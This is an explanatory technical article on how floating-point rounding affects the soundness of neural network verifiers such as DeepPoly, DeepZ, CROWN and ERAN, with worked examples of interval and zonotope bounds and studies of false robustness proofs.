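# Are neural network verifiers sound under floating-point arithmetic? DeepPoly, CROWN and branch-and-bound tools compared

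## Neural network verifiers and floating-point arithmetic

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network satisfies a property for every input in a given region. Testing cannot prove this, because a digit classifier that correctly labels ten thousand distorted images of a 7 may still misclassify the next one. A verifier instead computes bounds on the network's output over the whole region and checks the property against them. DeepPoly and CROWN are two well-known methods for computing these bounds. The strongest tools now combine such bounds with branch and bound, which splits a hard problem into cases until bounds that are quick to compute settle each one.

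The proofs usually treat a network as a function on real numbers, with no rounding. When the network runs on a computer, it uses rounded numbers, and so does the verifier. The rounding errors are tiny and don't matter for most purposes, but a proof covers every input in the region, so a single input where rounding changes the result makes it false.

### The robustness problem

Most of the work concerns classifiers and one property, robustness to small changes in the input. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define it in the usual way. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest one. For example, a network that labels an image x₀ as a 7 is robust at x₀ for a distance ε if 7 keeps the highest score for every x within ε of x₀. If distance means the largest change to any one pixel, ε = 0.1 lets every pixel change independently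 by up to a tenth of the range from black to white.

A small trick makes this easier to handle. Add one more layer to the network, which subtracts each class's score from the score of the correct class, and call the extended network f. Robustness then becomes

f(x) ≥ 0 for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε,

where the inequality has to hold for each output of f. If the image scores 9.1 as a 7 and 6.4 as a 1, the output for that pair is 2.7, and the question is whether any permitted change can drag it below zero. So the verifier needs a lower bound on f over the region. A bound of zero or more settles the matter. A negative bound settles nothing by itself, since the true minimum may lie well above it.

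This is why verifiers have three answers: "proved", "refuted" and "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property. Neither implies the other, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "proved" is complete by this definition. Completeness is computationally hard to achieve. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) note in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that the decision problem is NP-complete for the most popular kinds of network, and networks of more than a few million neurons remain a challenge. Incompleteness is an inconvenience, but unsoundness defeats the purpose of having a verifier, and rounding can make a verifier unsound.

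### Floating-point numbers

A floating-point number is scientific notation in base two. Carson (2026), in *Balancing Inexactness in Mixed Precision Matrix Computations*, writes it as

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − offset) × 1.significand

where the offset is a constant that lets the exponent field represent negative powers too. NVIDIA's *Floating Point and IEEE 754* (2026), a guide to the arithmetic standard that nearly all processors follow, uses −192 as an example. It equals −1 × 2^7 × 1.5, so the sign is negative, the exponent is 7 and the significand field holds the .5. The leading 1 takes up no memory because every normal number has one. A 32-bit number therefore stores 23 binary digits of significand and has 24 digits of precision.

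| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Stored significand bits | Unit roundoff u | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit (double) | 1 | 11 | 52 | 2^-53 ≈ 1.1 × 10^-16 | about 10^308 |
| 32-bit (single) | 1 | 8 | 23 | 2^-24 ≈ 6.0 × 10^-8 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| float16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 2^-11 ≈ 4.9 × 10^-4 | 6.55 × 10^4 |
| bfloat16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 2^-8 ≈ 3.9 × 10^-3 | 3.4 × 10^38 |

The bit counts come from *Mixed-Precision in High-Order Methods* (2025). The last two columns come from *Mixed-precision finite element kernels and assembly* (2024) and, for the 64-bit row, from Carson. The exponent bits determine how large and how small a number can get, while the significand bits determine how finely the numbers are spaced. bfloat16 is in effect the 32-bit format with most of its significand bits removed.

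Most real numbers fall between two floating-point numbers, so the hardware must round them to one or the other. For example, 2/3 has to be rounded because its binary expansion, 0.101010…, never ends. NVIDIA's guide lists four rounding modes: to the nearest number, up towards plus infinity, down towards minus infinity, and towards zero. The default is rounding to nearest, which picks the neighbour whose last binary digit is 0 when the exact result lies midway between two. The upward and downward modes are useful to verifiers because rounding a lower bound down and an upper bound up keeps the true value between them.

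The unit roundoff u is the largest relative error that one operation can make when rounding to nearest. For addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, Carson gives the rule

computed(x op y) = (x op y)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u,

which holds as long as the result is neither too large nor too small for the format. The other three modes allow up to twice that error. The rule covers a single operation. It sets no such limit on the relative error of a whole chain.

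The machine learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow use 32-bit numbers by default, but the hardware does not always use all 32 bits. According to PyTorch's documentation page *Numerical accuracy* (2021, last updated in 2026), convolutions on recent NVIDIA GPUs run by default in a mode that reads only the first 10 significand bits of each input. A nominally 32-bit image classifier may therefore do much of its computation on inputs with float16 precision.

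### A sum with more than one answer

In exact arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 equals 1. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, evaluated from left to right, the first sum is 16,777,217, which needs 25 binary digits, but the format holds only 24. The sum lies midway between the two nearest available numbers, 16,777,216 and 16,777,218. It rounds to the lower one, which is 2^24, so the subtraction gives 0. If the hardware rounds upwards instead, the sum becomes 16,777,218 and the answer is 2. In 64-bit arithmetic, which holds 53 binary digits, 16,777,217 fits exactly and the answer is 1.

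Each of these steps follows the standard. The 32-bit addition was off by one part in 16,777,217, just under the unit roundoff, and the subtraction was exact. But subtracting the large number meant that the addition's small error determined the whole result.

The order of addition also matters. Computed from left to right, 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 in both formats. Adding 2^24 and 1 first loses the 1, as above. Adding 1 and −2^24 first gives −16,777,215, which just fits into 24 binary digits, so the final answer is again 1. Floating-point addition is commutative (a + b equals b + a) but not associative, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c).

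Szász and colleagues write ω for the threshold at which adding 1 first has no effect. It is the smallest positive number in a format with a gap of 2 to the next larger number, which makes it 2^24 in 32-bit and 2^53 in 64-bit arithmetic. Under default rounding, ω + 1 = ω. Just above ω, ties can also round up, so adding 1 to ω + 2 gives ω + 4. From 2ω onwards, adding 1 never changes the number. More precision only moves the threshold, and 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 still gives 0 in 64-bit arithmetic. By the same definition, ω is 2,048 in float16 and 256 in bfloat16.

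The order of addition can also change the result when the numbers are not huge. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, where the next number after 1 is 1.0078125. Adding the two small numbers first makes a sum just large enough for the total to round up to 1.0078125, whereas adding each of them to 1 in turn leaves 1 both times. The two orders agree in 32-bit arithmetic. Adding more terms can produce many more results. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test that shuffled four positive numbers and their negatives 10,000 times and produced 102 different sums, although the exact sum is zero.

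### Expression trees

A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the products, often hundreds or thousands of them. An expression tree specifies the order and grouping of those additions, with the products as its leaves and one rounded addition at each fork. For four products, NVIDIA compares a serial tree, ((a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) + a₃b₃) + a₄b₄, with a parallel one, (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) + (a₃b₃ + a₄b₄), which two processors can split between them. Swapping the two inputs of an addition doesn't change the result, so *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) counts trees that differ only in this way as equivalent. Even so, there are 34,459,425 different trees for adding ten numbers.

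With the same summation tree, format and rounding mode, two machines that follow the standard get the same sum. The fused multiply-add instruction complicates this because it multiplies and adds with one rounding instead of two. In a 32-bit example from NVIDIA's guide, the fused instruction gives the exact answer, 2^-46, while separate steps give 0. Both results are correct under the standard.

### Why results differ between machines

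Programmers rarely choose the order in which the terms of a matrix product are added; the library uses whatever method is fast on the hardware at hand. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) measured the effect on image classifiers by running the same trained convolutional networks on 75 machines with one fixed version of TensorFlow. The same network and input produced up to 26 different output vectors.

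Sixty-four of the machines used only CPUs, and each of those reproduced its own results exactly. Results differed between machines mainly because of SIMD instructions, which process several numbers at once. A processor with 512-bit instructions can add sixteen 32-bit numbers at once, while an older one adds eight, so the two group the additions differently. Unexpectedly, results varied less when more cores were used. Nine processor types produced five different results with two cores and only three with sixteen, apparently because each of the sixteen cores had too little work to fill the wide instructions.

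GPU results were less reproducible, with 39 of 99 outputs changing from run to run on the same machine. Before the first inference, the library times several convolution algorithms once each on random data and keeps the fastest, so a momentary delay elsewhere in the computer can change which one it picks. One candidate is Winograd convolution, which transforms the image and the filter so that fewer multiplications are needed, then transforms the result back. This changes more than the order of a sum, because the intermediate numbers are different and rounding happens at different stages. On one GPU, 33 runs used six different sequences of algorithms and produced four different outputs.

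Schlögl and colleagues saw few changed labels on natural images. The difference in confidence is usually small. In their conference slides, an ordinary picture of a shirt gets a confidence of 0.98742348 on two Intel processors and 0.98742346 on an AMD one. The slides also show an input, found by search, that lies almost exactly between two classes. The Intel machines label it "Shirt" with confidence 0.50000011, and the AMD machine labels it "Coat" with confidence 0.49999996.

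More recent work has examined batch size, the number of inputs a machine processes together. Yuan and colleagues attribute the varying order of addition on GPUs to thread scheduling, which determines which parallel piece of work runs first. Thinking Machines disputes this for language models. Some GPU programs do add numbers in the order in which the cores finish, but the ordinary forward pass of a language model does not, and repeating one matrix product a thousand times gave the same bits every time. The order changes because the library changes its strategy with batch size. A small batch leaves many cores idle, so the library splits each long sum among several cores and combines the parts afterwards. On a busy server, the batch size depends on other people's requests, so the variation looks random to each user.

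The tree can also change with the data type, library version and chip generation, according to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026). *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends* (Möller, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) reports small differences between Intel, NVIDIA and Apple libraries that do the same job. PyTorch therefore does not guarantee bitwise identical results across releases or platforms, or between an item computed alone and the same item computed in a batch.

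How much this matters depends heavily on the number format. Yuan and colleagues ran language models under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, always taking the most probable next word. In bfloat16, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve combinations. In 32-bit arithmetic, it was zero. Long written answers exaggerate the effect because one changed word alters everything after it. A classifier makes a single pass, which is closer to what verifiers deal with, and Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) measured this case most directly in *Same Text, Different Prediction*. In 226,104 comparisons of text classifiers in 32-bit arithmetic, changing only the batch shape flipped no labels and moved probabilities by less than 0.001 percentage points. In bfloat16, it moved one prediction's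 probability by 56.7 percentage points. They also prove that a label can change only if the leading class was ahead by no more than the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities.

In practice, 32-bit classifiers are mostly safe on natural inputs, but a robustness proof covers every x within ε of x₀, including inputs nobody would meet by chance. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, searched for such inputs. They changed each pixel of a medical image by at most 0.03, so the search region had the same shape as the one in a robustness proof, and looked for a version that the model still classified correctly on one GPU but wrongly on several others. For models that take only images, the search succeeded on 21 to 43 percent of inputs. The comparison changes the whole software stack at once, so these disagreements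 cannot be attributed entirely to the order of addition.

### Rounding in the verifier and in the network

Rounding therefore affects both the bounds the verifier computes and the outputs of the deployed network, which quite possibly uses another floating-point format and another summation tree. The verifier usually cannot determine which format and tree the network uses. Manino and colleagues point out that ONNX, a common file format for exchanging networks, leaves out the necessary implementation details. Recovering them afterwards is laborious. *A Second-Moment Theory for Floating-Point Reduction Trees* (2026) reconstructs by hand the tree behind one summation in the NumPy library, for one version on one laptop chip, and finds a hierarchy with four levels.

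Rounding can also break properties that hold in exact arithmetic. The activation function SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), never decreases as x grows. Manino and colleagues show that its 32-bit version can decrease, giving 0.9375 at 15 but 0.93749994 at 15.00000286. A method that bounds the function by evaluating it only at the two ends of an interval relies on the function never decreasing.

The sum from earlier shows that rounding in the verifier and rounding in the deployed network can have different effects. Suppose that f computes (2^24 + 1 − 2^24) − 0.5. Its real-number value is 0.5, so f(x) ≥ 0 holds, and a careful 64-bit verifier will prove it. A 32-bit deployment that adds from left to right outputs −0.5. The proof holds for the real-number model but not for the deployed network, which is the gap between what Szász and colleagues call theoretical and practical soundness. If f instead computes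 0.5 − (2^24 + 1 − 2^24), its real-number value is −0.5 and the property is false, but a verifier that carelessly follows the same steps in 32-bit arithmetic gets 0.5 and reports "proved". The 32-bit deployment also gets 0.5, so the verifier is wrong about the real-number model but, by luck, right about the deployed network.

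## Three meanings of a sound verifier

Researchers who call a verifier sound can mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that the algorithm is sound if all arithmetic is exact. The proof usually goes layer by layer, showing that if the bounds entering a layer contain the true values, the bounds leaving it do too. This proof does not cover the program that implements the algorithm, because the program rounds its results.

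Theoretical soundness, as Szász and colleagues use the term, means that the bounds the verifier program computes in floating point contain the output of the real-number model. Practical soundness means that the bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce.

| Claim | Arithmetic in the verifier | What the bounds must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness of the algorithm | exact | the output of the real-number model |
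| Theoretical soundness | as the program really computes | the output of the real-number model |
| Practical soundness | as the program really computes | every output of the deployed network |

Papers don't use the term "theoretical soundness" consistently. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* contrasts it with the effects of rounding on an implementation, so there it means soundness as proved on paper. The same paper proposes a solver, JET, that rounds its intervals outwards so that they enclose the real value. Szász and colleagues would use "theoretical soundness" to describe that enclosure.

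Theoretical and practical soundness do not imply each other, as the two small networks built around 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 illustrate. (Szász and colleagues prove for interval methods in general that the theoretical kind does not imply the practical kind.)

### The deployed verification problem

Szász and colleagues write the real-number model as f(x; θ), where θ stands for the weights and biases. The deployed network is r(x; θ, E), where E is the deployment environment, meaning everything that fixes how the machine computes the network: number format, rounding, hardware, library, batch size and order of operations. The usual problem is to decide whether

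f(x; θ) ≥ 0 for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε. (1)

The deployed problem is to decide whether

r(x; θ, E) ≥ 0 for every such x that the deployed network can receive. (2)

The term r(x; θ, E) is a single output in a deterministic environment and a set of possible outputs in a stochastic one, where the inequality has to hold for every member of the set. Schlögl and colleagues ran one input 33 times on a GPU and got four different outputs, so the set for that input on that GPU has at least four members. The inequality has to hold even for outputs that rarely occur, because equation 2 contains no probabilities. The weights θ can also change, since a network trained in 32-bit arithmetic and deployed in bfloat16 has its weights rounded, and the verifier needs the rounded values.

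The input region also differs. The region in equation 1 contains infinitely many points, but a deployed network only receives numbers that its format can represent. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, restricts the guarantee to those inputs, which excludes nothing the network could receive. Limiting inputs to 8-bit images shrinks the region further, but still leaves too many images to check one by one. Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, count 3^3072 images within 1/255 of an image with 3,072 pixel values, because each value can decrease by one step, stay the same or increase by one step.

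Rounding can also shift the edge of the region. The decimal 0.3 has no finite binary expansion, so the nearest 32-bit number is about 0.30000001 and the nearest 64-bit number is very slightly below 0.3. If a 64-bit verifier uses ε = 0.3 and a 32-bit program brightens a black pixel by 0.3, the new image lies just outside the region the verifier covered.

Finally, rounding affects how the property must be stated. Suppose that an image of a 7 scores 9.1 as a 7 and 9.1000001 as a 1. The real-number margin is −0.0000001, so f(x) ≥ 0 is false and the network misclassifies the image. Near 9.1, 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00000095 apart, and both scores round to the same number. The margin becomes 0 and the inequality holds, but the two classes are tied, so the label depends on how the software breaks ties. NumPy and PyTorch both return the first of the tied classes, which here is the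 1, so the image still gets the wrong label. A property for a deployed network therefore needs a strict inequality or an explicit rule for ties. Murray requires every margin to be strictly positive.

Another problem comes from the layer that subtracts one score from another, which exists only in the verifier, since the deployed classifier just compares its scores. In exact arithmetic, a verifier can merge the subtraction into the last layer by subtracting one class's weights from the other's and computing a single sum. But the deployed network computes two sums, and their rounding errors need not cancel. Murray allows for the rounding errors in both sums.

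### A verifier that never rounds

Tobler and colleagues built a verifier that computes with exact fractions, and formally verified the program itself. It bounds how fast the margin between two classes can change as the input moves. If the margin at x is 2.7 and can change by at most 4 per unit of distance, then no input within 0.3 of x can bring it below 1.5. (Distance here is Euclidean, not the largest change to one pixel.) The verifier's own computation involves no rounding, so its theoretical soundness is hard to improve on.

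Murray tested this verifier's proofs against networks running in 32-bit arithmetic and found false proofs for all three image classifiers tried. Murray first searched for inputs very close to the boundary between two classes and found pairs of inputs, roughly 4 × 10^-8 to 2 × 10^-6 apart, that the verifier had declared safe but that the running network labelled differently. The distances were larger in float16, between 4 × 10^-4 and 9 × 10^-3, and smaller in 64-bit arithmetic, at 5 × 10^-15 or less.

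A distance of 10^-7 matters little in practice. Murray's second search used ordinary test images and the usual evaluation distances, 0.3 for the handwritten digits, and found no false proofs. This doesn't prove that none exist, but it is consistent with the arithmetic. The verifier overestimates how far the margin can fall, and most images pass with room to spare, so a tiny rounding error is unlikely to change the result.

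That safety depends on the rounding errors being small, which the verifier never checks. To show this, Murray added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and a compensating constant to the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes cancel almost perfectly. In 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers cause rounding errors, as in 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, and the gap between the real-number model and the deployed network grows about a millionfold. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent. The verifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images as robust at a distance of 0.3, but for 24 of those Murray found another 8-bit image within that distance that the deployed network labelled differently. The same method produced 204 false proofs on a classifier of clothing images and 370 on one of small colour photographs. These counts are lower bounds, since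 the search can miss cases.

An attacker had to choose the weights to produce failures at normal distances, so the experiment is poor evidence of how often ordinary networks fail. It does show that more precision in the verifier, even infinite precision, cannot turn theoretical soundness into practical soundness, because the verifier still lacks information about how the deployed network computes its outputs in floating point.

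### A verifier that copies one machine

A verifier at the opposite extreme reproduces one machine's arithmetic exactly, including the order of additions. Suppose a network computes (2^24 − 2^24 + 1) − 0.5. A machine that works from left to right in 32-bit arithmetic gets 0.5, and the verifier correctly reports that the output is never negative on that machine. A second machine adds 2^24 and 1 first and gets −0.5, so the proof does not hold there. The second machine may well be the same computer after a library update or with a larger batch.

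Practical soundness is always soundness for some E, so a claim that leaves E out is incomplete. A description of the chip is not enough to reproduce E faithfully. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* notes that the arithmetic standard applies to the environment the programmer sees, which includes both hardware and software. It adds that the standard leaves out functions such as sine and cosine, which different mathematical libraries may round differently. Networks whose activation functions use exponentials have the same problem.

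The alternative is to let E range over many machines at once. For a sum of n products, Murray uses a classical bound that holds for every order of addition. Apart from a tiny term for numbers near zero, the error is at most

γₙ = (1 + u)^n − 1

times the sum of the products' absolute values. With 784 inputs, γₙ is about 0.00005 in 32-bit arithmetic but about 0.47 in float16. A bound that allows every order is therefore cheap in one format and close to useless in the other. It also assumes that the machine follows the standard rounding model. Murray leaves fused operators, hardware-specific code and reduced-precision accelerators to future work.

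### Which network should the proof be about?

The real-number model has advantages as a target. The weights and the list of layers define it completely, so every verifier can work on the same question, and the answer doesn't depend on the hardware. If one tool proves a property of this model and another refutes it, at least one of them has a fault, whereas tools that disagree about a deployed network may have assumed different machines. The standard file formats also suit this target, because ONNX lacks implementation details and the first version of VNN-LIB, the usual language for writing down properties, has no way to state which number type the verifier should assume.

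A proof about the real-number model can also be one part of a proof about the deployed one. If a second proof shows that rounding never moves the output by more than δ anywhere in the region, then f(x; θ) ≥ δ guarantees that the deployed output is at least zero. People tend to skip this second proof. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) observes that most publications implicitly assume that a guarantee carries over to the implementation, and calls this problem the implementation gap.

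Cordeiro and colleagues describe a gap between the network that is verified and the program that runs, which exists even before any rounding. Someone converts the original network to ONNX, often partly by hand and without any check that the two agree. The verifier then examines the ONNX version, and nothing translates that version back into the program that runs. Rounding widens the gap, as do shortcuts that programmers take for speed, such as fusing two layers into one. Software may also subtract a constant from every score before computing class probabilities, which avoids overflow and makes no difference in exact arithmetic. Cordeiro and colleagues would accept either verifying the actual program or proving that guarantees about the idealised network extend to it.

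The gap between real and floating-point arithmetic also affects negative answers. Cordeiro and colleagues mention competition benchmarks on which a real-number verifier found counterexamples that did not exist in the floating-point implementation. A developer could waste time trying to repair a fault that the deployed network doesn't have, although such counterexamples don't make the verifier unsound.

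The main argument for verifying the deployed network rather than a real-number model of it is that only the deployed network can cause harm. Manino and colleagues recall that number-conversion errors in ordinary software destroyed a 370-million-dollar rocket and caused deaths when an air-defence missile failed. Neither case involved a neural network, but both show that correct mathematics does not protect against a faulty implementation. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) reports false proofs from two verifiers and concludes that users who want sound results have few choices, especially if they run networks on accelerated software.

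Verifying the deployed network is also much harder at present. Manino and colleagues wrote networks and parts of networks as C programs, which specify many details that ONNX omits, and ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on them. Across 912 problems, the tools averaged 11 percent correct verdicts and 3 percent incorrect ones, with the rest undecided. The direct approach to practical soundness therefore currently relies on tools that are themselves unsound in some cases.

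The deployed network seems the right target for anyone who intends to rely on a proof, and the real-number model seems right for comparing algorithms. Either is legitimate as long as the claim specifies which one it covers, but claims of "floating-point soundness" often don't. The documentation of *ERAN*, ETH Zurich's collection of verifiers that includes DeepPoly, describes the software as "sound under floating point arithmetic", except for the parts that call an outside optimisation solver. That could mean either theoretical or practical soundness.

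The claim is explicit for one member of the collection, GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors. Müller and colleagues write that it captures all results possible under different rounding modes and orders of execution, which is a claim of practical soundness for a very wide E. Szász and colleagues dispute ERAN's claim for stochastic environments, where the order of addition can vary from run to run. They argue that bounds computed in one order need not contain the results of another.

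Murray calls ERAN floating-point sound, but adds a condition about the number format. As shipped, GPUPoly analyses either a 64-bit network in 64-bit arithmetic or a 32-bit network in 32-bit arithmetic. On Murray's classifier of clothing images, the 64-bit setting verified 49.43 percent of test images as both correctly classified and robust. The 32-bit setting, which matches the deployed network, verified 0.02 percent.

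## Interval, DeepZ and DeepPoly bounds with outward rounding

Verifiers that account for rounding compute their bounds with plain intervals, DeepZ or DeepPoly. These methods describe a neuron's possible values in different ways, so some give tighter bounds than others. They guard against rounding errors in nearly the same way, by replacing single numbers with small intervals and widening those intervals at every rounding.

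### Interval bounds

The simplest method stores one lower and one upper bound for each neuron. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) lists the rules. Adding [l₁, u₁] and [l₂, u₂] gives [l₁ + l₂, u₁ + u₂]. A positive weight multiplies both ends of an interval, and a negative weight also swaps them. ReLU, the most common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Finding the bounds this way takes about twice as much computation as running the network once.

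With outward rounding, the verifier rounds each lower bound down and each upper bound up. In the earlier example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, the first addition in 32-bit arithmetic gives the interval [2^24, 2^24 + 2], and subtracting 2^24 leaves [0, 2]. This interval contains the exact value, 1, as well as 0 and 2, which a 32-bit machine gets when it rounds to nearest and upwards, respectively.

Szász and colleagues prove that this works for every sum, provided the verifier uses the same format and expression tree as the network. The proof goes up the tree from the leaves. Suppose the network's two partial results lie inside the verifier's two intervals. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the network's rounded sum lies between the rounded-down sum of the lower ends and the rounded-up sum of the upper ends, which are the ends of the verifier's new interval.

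The format condition matters because in 64-bit arithmetic the same sum gives [1, 1], which contains the real value but neither 0 nor 2. Interval bounds with outward rounding are theoretically sound in any format and any order. They are practically sound if the verifier's format and tree match the deployed network's, but otherwise practical soundness is not guaranteed.

Interval bounds can be loose even without rounding. If x lies in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic bounds x − x by [−2, 2] because it treats the two copies of x as unrelated numbers. DeepZ and DeepPoly are designed to reduce this looseness.

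### A small network

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced DeepPoly, work through a network small enough to follow by hand. Its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. There are two hidden layers of two neurons:

a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

c = ReLU(a + b), d = ReLU(a − b)

The scores of the two classes are s₁ = c + d + 1 and s₂ = d, and the property to verify is that s₁ − s₂ is always above zero. It holds because the d cancels and a + b is never negative, so s₁ − s₂ equals a + b + 1, which lies between 1 and 3.

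Interval bounds put x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ in [−2, 2], so a and b lie in [0, 2]. Then a + b lies in [0, 4] and a − b in [−2, 2], so c lies in [0, 4] and d in [0, 2]. The scores lie in [1, 7] and [0, 2], and their difference lies in [−1, 7]. The lower bound is negative, so the verifier has to return "unknown".

Part of the loss comes from the last subtraction, which treats the d in s₁ and the d in s₂ as unrelated. A verifier that merges this subtraction into the last layer avoids this loss and gets [1, 5], which is enough for a proof here. The rest of the loss comes from a + b. The neuron a reaches 2 only when both inputs are 1, and then b is 0, but the intervals don't capture this. In a deep network, such losses build up in every layer.

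### DeepZ

DeepZ, which ERAN lists as DeepZono, tracks how neurons' values are related. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) write each neuron as an affine form, which is a centre plus multiples of noise terms e₁, e₂ and so on, each an unknown number between −1 and 1. Together, the neurons' affine forms describe a zonotope, a symmetric solid with flat faces. Two neurons that depend on the same input share its noise term, so the shared part can cancel when the network subtracts one from the other.

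Additions and multiplications by a weight are exact in this representation, apart from rounding. ReLU is harder. If the input x of a ReLU is never negative, the form passes through unchanged, and if x is never positive, the output is 0. In the remaining case, x ranges from l < 0 to u > 0 and the graph of ReLU has a bend in it, which no affine form can follow. DeepZ encloses the graph in a parallelogram with two vertical sides and two sides of slope λ:

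ReLU(x) = λx + μ + μ·e_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l))

Here e_new is a new noise term, and for every x some value of it between −1 and 1 makes the equation true. Parallelograms with other slopes would also be valid, but Singh and colleagues prove that this slope gives the smallest area.

In the small network, x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂. Both first-layer ReLUs have inputs from −2 to 2, so λ and μ are 0.5 and

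a = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂ + 0.5e₃, b = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂ + 0.5e₄.

When the network adds these, e₂ cancels, and a + b = 1 + e₁ + 0.5e₃ + 0.5e₄. That lies in [−1, 3]. The upper end beats the 4 from plain intervals, but the lower end is worse, since the parallelogram extends below zero and ReLU never does. The next ReLU therefore has l = −1 and u = 3, with λ = 0.75 and μ = 0.375, which gives

c = 1.125 + 0.75e₁ + 0.375e₃ + 0.375e₄ + 0.375e₅.

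In s₁ − s₂, the form for d cancels term by term and leaves c + 1, which lies in [0.25, 4]. The lower bound is positive, so DeepZ proves the property.

### DeepPoly

DeepPoly stores four things for each neuron: a linear lower bound, a linear upper bound, and two plain numbers that bound its value. The linear bounds are expressions in earlier neurons. For a ReLU whose input ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the upper bound is always the straight line from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u). The lower bound depends on which side of zero has more of the range:

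0 ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l) if u ≤ −l

x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l) if u > −l

The lower bounds 0 and x are both valid in either case. Singh and colleagues keep only one because each neuron with two lower bounds would double the number of combinations to track, which soon becomes unmanageable. The enclosed area is u(u − l)/2 with the lower bound 0 and −l(u − l)/2 with x, and they keep the bound that gives the smaller area.

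DeepPoly uses back-substitution to turn linear bounds into numbers. To find a lower bound on an expression, it replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with that neuron's linear lower bound, and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its linear upper bound. This gives an expression in terms of the previous layer. DeepPoly repeats the process until only the network's inputs are left, then inserts their ranges. The whole benefit comes from inserting numbers only at the end, because terms from different neurons can cancel at every step before that.

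For the small network, u = −l = 2 in the first layer, so

0 ≤ a ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1, 0 ≤ b ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1.

Adding the upper bounds gives a + b ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3, and adding the lower bounds gives a + b ≥ 0. The second layer's first ReLU therefore changes nothing, and c = a + b exactly. DeepPoly cancels d in the final difference, c + d + 1 − d, before substituting anything, which leaves c + 1 = a + b + 1, in [1, 4].

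| Quantity | True range | Intervals | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | [0, 2] | [0, 4] | [−1, 3] | [0, 3] |
| s₁ − s₂ | [1, 3] | [−1, 7] | [0.25, 4] | [1, 4] |

DeepPoly gives the tightest bounds here, and its lower bound of 1 is exact, partly by luck. In the first layer u equals −l, so the two lower bounds for ReLU enclose the same area and the rule has to break a tie. If it had picked a ≥ x₁ + x₂ and b ≥ x₁ − x₂ instead, the lower bound on a + b would have been 2x₁, which can be as low as −2. The lower bound on s₁ − s₂ would then have been −1, and the proof would have failed. A rounding error in l or u can change which bound is chosen and so make a proof fail, but it doesn't affect soundness here because both bounds are valid.

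DeepPoly is also not tighter than DeepZ for every expression. For example, a − 0.5(x₁ + x₂), which a network could compute by letting its input skip a layer, equals half the absolute value of x₁ + x₂ and lies between 0 and 1. DeepZ gets exactly [0, 1], while DeepPoly gets [−1, 1] with either lower bound. However, Singh and colleagues found DeepPoly more precise than DeepZ on all their benchmarks.

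DeepZ and DeepPoly bounds take longer to compute than interval bounds. DeepZ makes a single pass through the network, but the number of noise terms grows with every ReLU it approximates. DeepPoly substitutes back to the inputs for every neuron in every layer. Müller and colleagues estimate that this takes up to the order of n²N³ operations for n layers of N neurons. The original CPU implementation took a median of 271 seconds per image on a digit classifier with 88,000 neurons.

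### Interval coefficients and Miné's error terms

So far the arithmetic has been exact, because the weights are whole numbers and the slopes are simple fractions. If a ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 2, however, the slope u/(u − l) is 2/3, which in 32-bit arithmetic lies between the neighbours 0.66666663 and 0.66666669. Rounding the slope to either neighbour is not enough by itself to keep the upper bound safe, because the rounded line may dip below the true line on one side of zero. A steeper slope lowers the line where x is negative, and a shallower slope lowers it where x is positive.

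ERAN's bounding methods run on ELINA, a library of numerical routines from the same group. The floating-point versions of these methods use intervals as coefficients, storing the floating-point numbers on either side of a value such as 2/3. For example, (2/3)x + 2/3 becomes [0.66666663, 0.66666669]·x + [0.66666663, 0.66666669], which stands for every line with a slope and an offset in those ranges. Singh and colleagues describe this for both DeepZ and DeepPoly, with all interval operations rounding outwards.

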